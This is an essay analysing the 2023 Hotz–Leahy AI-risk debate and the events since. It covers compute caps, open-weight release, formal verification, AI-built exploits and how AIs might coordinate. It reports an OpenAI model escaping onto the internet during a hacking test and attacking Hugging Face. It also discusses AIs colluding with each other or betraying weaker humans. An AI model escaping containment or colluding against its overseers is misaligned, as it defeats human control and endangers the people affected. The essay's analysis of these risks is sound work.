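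Hotz's thousand AIs would also have to differ from one another. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a trick that turns one copy against its owner may work on all of them.

Leahy found it odd that Hotz wanted to make an unstable world more stable by adding more contenders with more energy. Hotz replied that the world had become very stable in the last hundred years, and that this scared him. He counted only about two and a half truly sovereign countries, naming the United States, China and maybe Russia. He thought a proper contest would have intelligence spread across the galaxy, where even a hostile idea needs a year to cross a light year. These views explain why Hotz wants more contenders, but not why more contenders would be safer, which was Leahy's question. For now, they would also all be on one planet.

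### A cap on anyone's share of compute

The argument depends on rough equality, so Hotz proposed a law to protect it. He would forbid any organisation from holding 51% of the world's compute, or perhaps even 20%, instead of setting a fixed limit as Leahy proposed. He borrowed the idea of a "51 percent attack" from cryptocurrencies, where anyone who controls most of a network's computing power can rewrite its recent transactions. He especially wanted to stop any single training run from using a large part of the world's compute, and the transcript has him apologising to "Sam Walton", surely meaning Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

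Whether any company would break such a law today depends on whether the limit applies to the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put Google's share of chip ownership at about a quarter, but about half of Google's capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power the leading developers used. The last column of the table divides those estimates by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thought were running at the end of 2025.

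| Company | Share of world AI compute it owned | Share its AI developers used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | about 10% |
| Meta | about 10% | about 6% |
| OpenAI | almost none | about 11% |
| Anthropic | almost none | about 7% |
| SpaceXAI | most of what it used | about 4% |

Nobody is near 51%, and Google exceeds 20% only if we count all the compute it owns. A limit on single training runs would have even less effect, because OpenAI spent about half its compute serving customers and much of the rest on experiments. But the 20% cap could matter soon. In Epoch's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and keep growing a third faster than the rest of the world, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

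A deeper problem with the cap is that five organisations could own all the compute between them, so it would permit the few all-powerful entities he feared. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so if the US government nationalised them, as he feared it would do to Nvidia, it would immediately own more than 51%.

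Leahy called the proposal sensible if everyone had equally good software and attack was not much easier than defence, but he doubted both conditions. Leahy, who had trained very large models, said open source was far behind because it lacked many of the secret tricks. Somebody, almost certainly Hotz, suggested forcing the companies to publish them. Leahy also thought more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to "break the world" with the right software, and a cap on shares does not address that risk.

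The software gap has turned out smaller than Leahy suggested. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argued that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores. The British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for earlier models.

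At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag gives the leader roughly a twofold advantage, and a seven-month lag nearly a fourfold one. Someone running a model at home is further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, which at METR's pace means an advantage of up to tenfold. Hotz had been willing to accept a tenfold advantage, so he can still claim that the balance holds on software. He can't claim this on hardware, because the owner of one tinybox faces a company using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

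### Posting it on GitHub

Leahy then asked what would happen if the two of them ran the powerful algorithm from their basements before it had spread, and it escaped their control. Hotz asked how it could gain power with so many other AIs opposing it. Leahy pointed out that there were no others yet. "You've ruined my entire assumption," Hotz said, and agreed that in that case they had a real problem.

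Hotz's solution was to post the algorithm on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as soon as they discovered it. He said that if they kept it secret, federal agents would come to the door and take it, and the worst people would end up with it. Publishing does prevent a monopoly, but Leahy had supposed that nobody could control the system, so publishing would give everybody a system they couldn't control. Hotz would be relying on the copies to restrain one another before anyone had seen whether they do.

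Leahy asked who would be more likely to kill everyone with a stolen system, federal agents or the small minority of e/acc followers who openly want AI to replace humanity. Hotz said the agents were more likely to kill everyone, and the e/acc people to kill a large majority. He thought that killing every human is very hard and takes deliberate malice, and that mass wireheading, which he expected from a world government, is worse than a big war in which everyone dies. He said most e/acc people would only want spaceships, while a government would ask how it would collect taxes from them. Leahy said he knew many federal officials and had not met one who wanted to maximise deaths. If extinction takes malice, as Hotz claimed, then the people to worry about are those who say they want it, which supports Leahy's side. Hotz's point about wireheading also didn't address Leahy's question, which was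 about killing everyone.

Hotz granted that open release would put potentially lethal technology into the hands of people who would misuse it, but argued that everybody else would have it too. He compared this to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that society accepts even though terrorists use it: "They're coordinating bombings on Signal right now." Leahy agreed that Signal was a great good. But Signal only hides what bombers say to each other, and they still need a bomb. An AI able to design weapons would give them something harder to get than private communication. Leahy said the question was whether such an AI would help attackers or defenders more.

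### Software security as a test

Hotz, whose field is computer security, named formal verification as the defence in his Azure example. An engineer specifies what a program must or must never do and proves mathematically that it complies on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. A correct proof is an exception to Hotz's rule that a weaker intelligence can never hold out against a stronger one, because even a superintelligence can't find an input that crashes a program if none exists.

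The obstacle to formal verification was the labour it required. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected AI to bring the technique into ordinary software engineering. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented results from work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. It reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the same result.

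These proofs cover far from all of Azure's security. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that programs will not crash when data enters at 239 points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a simplified model of one kind of computer. A program can meet that standard and still send a customer's files to the wrong person. The software underneath can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified version of zlib, a compression program, revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.

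The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed the danger of unverified software. PHP runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to turn these bugs into attacks that could seize a server without a password. The team told the maintainers, who released fixes on 21 October.

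*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts began on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity started soon after the fixes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the new version. Many took their sites offline as a precaution, and Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

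The defenders won that round because the researchers kept quiet until a fix existed. If Calif had followed Hotz's rule and posted its discovery on GitHub as soon as it worked, most of the web would have been open to attack. Even publishing the fix first is risky, since attackers can study it to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

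In April 2026, Anthropic took the opposite approach to Hotz's and gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. This relied on the kind of trusted elite Hotz objected to. About two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Open-weight models are about half a year behind, so a head start of this kind gives defenders months, and they have been slow to fix flaws in that time. The security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

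VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, the same share as before the surge in AI discoveries, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, a steady share means that attackers exploit twice as many.

One event in 2026 came close to Hotz's picture of one AI resisting another. During a test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a hospital can't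 change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The incident supports Hotz on one point, because Hugging Face could use the model without asking a rival company for permission. But the attack had gone on for days while OpenAI wasn't watching.

Computer security gives Hotz's argument some support in the long run, because a proof that software is secure can keep attackers out permanently. In the short run, attackers have the advantage because they need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to fix thousands of machines that belong to other people.

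Defence may be harder in biology than in computing. Mowshowitz argued that hackers give gradual warning because they break into soft targets before hard ones, while a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or can't. Nor can anyone send a fix to every human body overnight. The nearest equivalent is screening orders at the companies that make DNA. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that the companies' screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of those most likely to work. This improved defence relied on suppliers who had agreed to screen their orders, and it didn't involve personal AIs.

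### The doomsday device

Leahy asked whether Hotz would still want to distribute power if anyone could build a weapon in their kitchen, out of pliers and duct tape, that destroyed the universe and allowed no defence. Hotz said that in that case "we're dead no matter what", and that this might be why nobody has heard from aliens.

Hotz was asking what to do if attack is not favoured, because he thought nothing would help otherwise. Leahy thought this was the wrong way round. He wanted to know whether people could survive even if attack is favoured, and thought that with enough coordination they could. Hotz replied that he would rather die in those worlds, because survival would require "some unbelievable degree of tyranny".

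That answer contradicts Hotz's first one, because if tyranny could prevent the weapon, people are not dead no matter what. Hotz would rather die than live under tyranny, and he is entitled to make that choice for himself. But someone who posts a dangerous algorithm on GitHub makes the choice for everybody, including people who would accept a good deal of government control to stay alive.

Leahy denied that tyranny was necessary. He asked whether he and Hotz could agree not to destroy the planet, and then whether they could include Scarfe. Hotz said yes, up to Dunbar's number, the 150 or so people with whom one person can keep up a relationship. Leahy thought he could get far more people to agree. Anyone who joined would lose the freedom to build the device, but most people would hardly notice the restriction.

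How intrusive a pact must be depends on what it has to monitor. Hotz is right about a weapon that could be made in a kitchen, since enforcing a ban on it would mean inspecting every kitchen. Training a leading AI model still takes a huge data centre, and a few companies own most of the chips. That concentration, which Hotz feared, makes light control possible, at least until good enough models can be trained on ordinary hardware. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 partly supports both men. It banned a whole class of weapons without turning its members into tyrannies, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on making the weapons in secret.

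Hotz objected that AI was nothing like the kitchen device because it could do so much good. Leahy replied that a general-purpose AI could find the device if it exists. Hotz said humans could too, and Leahy agreed that humanity was already on a timer, but said that AI speeds it up and only better coordination can pause it. Hotz accepted that humanity will unlock a doomsday device and that AI will make it come sooner, but he still thought any pause would end worse than giving AI to everybody. His argument therefore needed the many AIs to protect people from the device as well as from one another, and he did not explain how they would.

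The coordination Leahy favoured had its first real test among AI developers in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its work twice. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Some AI researchers and company staff signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in favour of a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be much faster than today's. Altman didn't sign it. Mowshowitz thought the easiest first step was an antitrust waiver, so that the companies' lawyers wouldn't forbid them to test each other's models and make safety agreements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver.

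On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Leahy had described coordination as something people invent and improve. American competition law is an earlier invention of that kind, and it exists to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back.

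## Reactions, and what each man argued afterwards

Commentators wrote very little about the Leahy debate. Twelve days later, on 15 August 2023, Hotz debated Yudkowsky, which got more attention. Mowshowitz, in *AI #25*, thought the first half of that debate went well but that overall it covered too much in too little depth. He quoted Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who hadn't heard Hotz "give a single interesting response". Mowshowitz mostly agreed, though he praised Hotz for arguing in good faith.

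### Hotz against Yudkowsky

Hotz, writing as geohot the next day, said the crux was whether AIs would look like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices". A formal system follows explicit rules, so people can prove things about what it will do. A weight matrix is a table of a neural network's weights, which allow no such proofs. Hotz expected AIs to stay something like weight matrices forever, and thought this was good.

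The two also disagreed about whether AIs would write software in languages made for formal verification, such as Coq and Lean. Hotz said that people rarely use these languages because working programs are harder to find in them, and that the same would be true for machines. He argued that an AI that wrote no bugs would be coding too slowly and would lose to its competitors.

Hotz had told Leahy that formal verification would let an AI guarding Azure keep out an equally clever one. His argument to Yudkowsky that competition forces every AI to ship bugs is hard to reconcile with this, because the AI guarding Azure would ship bugs too. The proofs that Claude has since written for 123 software libraries suggest that what Hotz told Leahy was closer to the truth.

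His other arguments were about the limits of intelligence. He wrote that search and optimization "are not magic, they are just hard". He argued that people who accept that a superintelligence can't crack the keys of AES, a standard cipher, should also accept that it can't design working diamond nanobots at the first attempt. The comparison is weaker than it looks because AES, unlike chemistry, was designed specifically to defeat anyone searching for the key. He is right, though, that being very intelligent does not make every problem easy.

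He also thought that the brain was close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and that chips were 10 to 10,000 times above it. That would leave machines little room to become more efficient than people. But his own estimate of the brain's computing power contradicts this. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at the limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hotz credited the brain with 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which works out to more than 300,000 bits per operation, and ordinary arithmetic needs far fewer. If his estimate is right, machines much more efficient than the brain are physically possible, though people may not be able to build them.

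He ended the post by writing that an economy that doubled every day would be scary, but one that doubled every two years "sounds awesome".

### Whether rival AIs could make a deal

The most important disagreement for the argument with Leahy was about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs must each decide, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack the other. If both hold back, each ends up with 3 units of resources. If both attack, each ends up with 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. Each AI gets more by attacking whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

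Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences would find a way to cooperate, because they would have a strong reason to and would be clever enough. Hotz was "99% sure" that this was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time.

Hotz's safety plan depends on the answer, because it relies on rival AIs blocking one another. If AIs can bind themselves to an agreement, they can stop fighting and divide up the energy, land and chips. Humans would be left out unless they had something to offer or could enforce a share. A thousand AIs that kept to such a deal would be as hard to resist as the singleton he feared.

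Hotz knew that MIRI had a partial answer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, studies programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof about the other. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot's design guarantees that if S is provable, it is true. S is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that always attacks, because it can't prove that the program will cooperate.

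The original result gives the programs unlimited time to look for proofs. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, later proved a version for programs with limited time. Hotz also objected that he couldn't see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other. His point about inscrutable matrices applies here, because nobody can prove much about a system that nobody can read. He added that his source code was the last thing he would show to someone he was negotiating with.

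That second objection seems inconsistent with his support for open-source AI, since any rival could read the code. Even then, an AI would have to check that its rival was really running the published version. AIs might also avoid having to read each other's minds by handing the negotiation to a short program that both can understand, much as companies use contracts. Each would still need some assurance that the other would obey the result. Hotz is probably right that two arbitrary neural networks could not give each other a proof.

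But this matters less than he thought, because rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate without proofs. Two petrol stations across the road from each other can keep their prices high for years without a contract, because each owner knows the other would match a price cut by the next morning. This works when both expect to keep dealing with each other, can see what the other has done, and can survive being cheated once. AIs of equal strength, as Hotz wanted, would often meet these conditions. Having many AIs would help Hotz's case, because a cartel of fifty is harder to hold together than a cartel of two. However, a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and copies of the same model may easily predict one another.

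A human dealing with a much stronger AI is in a worse position. If the AI betrays him and wins, he can't punish it in a later round, so for him the game is played only once. Hotz had told Leahy that he would treat his AI as a friend and hope for the best. Hotz should expect it to betray him, by his own reasoning about the one-shot dilemma, unless it cares about him for some other reason.

Even if Hotz is right that AIs could never make peace, people would not necessarily be safe, since a permanent war between superintelligences would be dangerous to live near.

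### Leahy on open release and competition

Later that August, Leahy returned to open release, calling Roon's position "straightforwardly obvious" in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted. Roon had written that aligning a superintelligence may be hard, but that releasing one for anybody to modify "seems explicitly catastrophic". He thought nuclear weapons were stable in the hands of the states that have them, but would not give the Islamic State a nuclear submarine, because nobody could hurt the group as badly as it could hurt them.

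The submarine example points to a gap in Hotz's argument for a balance of power. Rivals restrain each other partly through fear of retaliation, which deters only those with something to lose. Equal power does not deter a person who is willing to die, or an AI that can copy itself somewhere out of reach.

In February 2024 Leahy returned to Machine Learning Street Talk to debate Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who writes as "Beff Jezos". Hotz shared that movement's distrust of central control. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) describes Verdon as stressing growth, adaptability and the dangers of too much legislation. The debate ran for about three hours, twice as long as the one with Hotz.

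The discussion with Verdon opened with the question of whether any technology should be banned. Hotz had told Leahy that nothing short of tyranny could stop people from building a doomsday device. Leahy and Verdon went from leaded petrol to a method of causing false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in its path. Governments got rid of leaded petrol without tyranny, but they took about a century, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. They had that long because the poisoning was gradual and measurable. Nobody would survive a vacuum collapse to learn from it, so a ban would have to come before the first one. Leahy and Hotz disagreed about which of these AI resembles.

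Leahy's main addition was the argument that a society has to put bounds on competition. Companies may undercut each other but may not shoot each other's staff, and the state enforces this by force. This answers Hotz better than Leahy did in 2023, when he mostly described how peaceful people had become. Hotz had presented a choice between free rivalry and a power that crushes everyone, but most of the rivalry he admired, including his own company's with Nvidia, takes place under rules that a state enforces. Hotz would presumably reply that nobody enforces such rules on states, and that a government with sole control of AGI would soon stop obeying its own.

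The debate also returned to open release, this time with the designs of the F-16 fighter jet as the example, and then to whether new technology favours attack or defence. The F-16 comparison makes open-source AI look safer than it is, because someone who downloads a fighter's plans still needs a factory, an engine supplier and a trained pilot, while a downloaded model is already finished and needs only computers to run. Leahy had welcomed the low cost of experimenting on a finished model when he was at EleutherAI, but it helps attackers as much as academics.

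### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

Leahy has since changed jobs, and his demands have become stricter. In June 2025 he appeared on the podcast The Great Simplification, in an episode called "Algorithmic Cancer". The description in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy* includes the question of whether anyone has the technical ability to guide where AI is going, which was his first point against Hotz two years earlier. He ran Conjecture until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast's *Episode 960*, and is now US Director of ControlAI, a campaign group. ControlAI wants laws that prohibit the development of superintelligence, and says citizens have sent their elected officials more than 195,000 messages in support.

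In 2023 Leahy asked for a temporary cap on compute and "a few years" to understand the problem. His newer view, as the Modern CTO Podcast summarises it, is that an outright ban may be the safest path. *A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI published in 2024, proposes measures meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Leahy once thought good researchers might need 10 years to solve the control problem.

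Unlike a compute cap, a ban on superintelligence would cover a design that needed very little compute, but it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they may not know what a model can do until somebody has trained it. An American law also binds only Americans, so Hotz's question about a rival that doesn't hold back is still open. Leahy's move does answer an earlier complaint that he praised coordination without naming an institution that could bring it about, because he now works for one that is trying to do so.

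Hotz's view of AI has changed more than his politics. In 2023 he dismissed the weaknesses of language models, saying the next one would do better. In a September 2025 blog post, *AI Coding*, he compared AI that writes code to a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. In his view, a prompt is just code in a vaguer language. He cited a METR study in which experienced developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

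That study tested the tools of early 2025, and the comparison to a compiler is much weaker now. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have grown many times over since then. AI can now do some tasks that would take a skilled person a day, including deciding what code to write, which a compiler doesn't do. Hotz could easily have explained this difference in 2023.

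In June 2026 Hotz published *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, whose title suggests that predictions of catastrophe help AI companies justify their valuations to investors. This fits his old suspicion of anyone who calls AI too dangerous for the public while continuing to build it. The companies do have such an interest, since a product seems more valuable if people believe it is powerful enough to end the world. Hotz also has a commercial interest in people running AI at home. The accusation doesn't fit Leahy, who left an AI company to campaign for a ban that would wipe out much of these companies' value.
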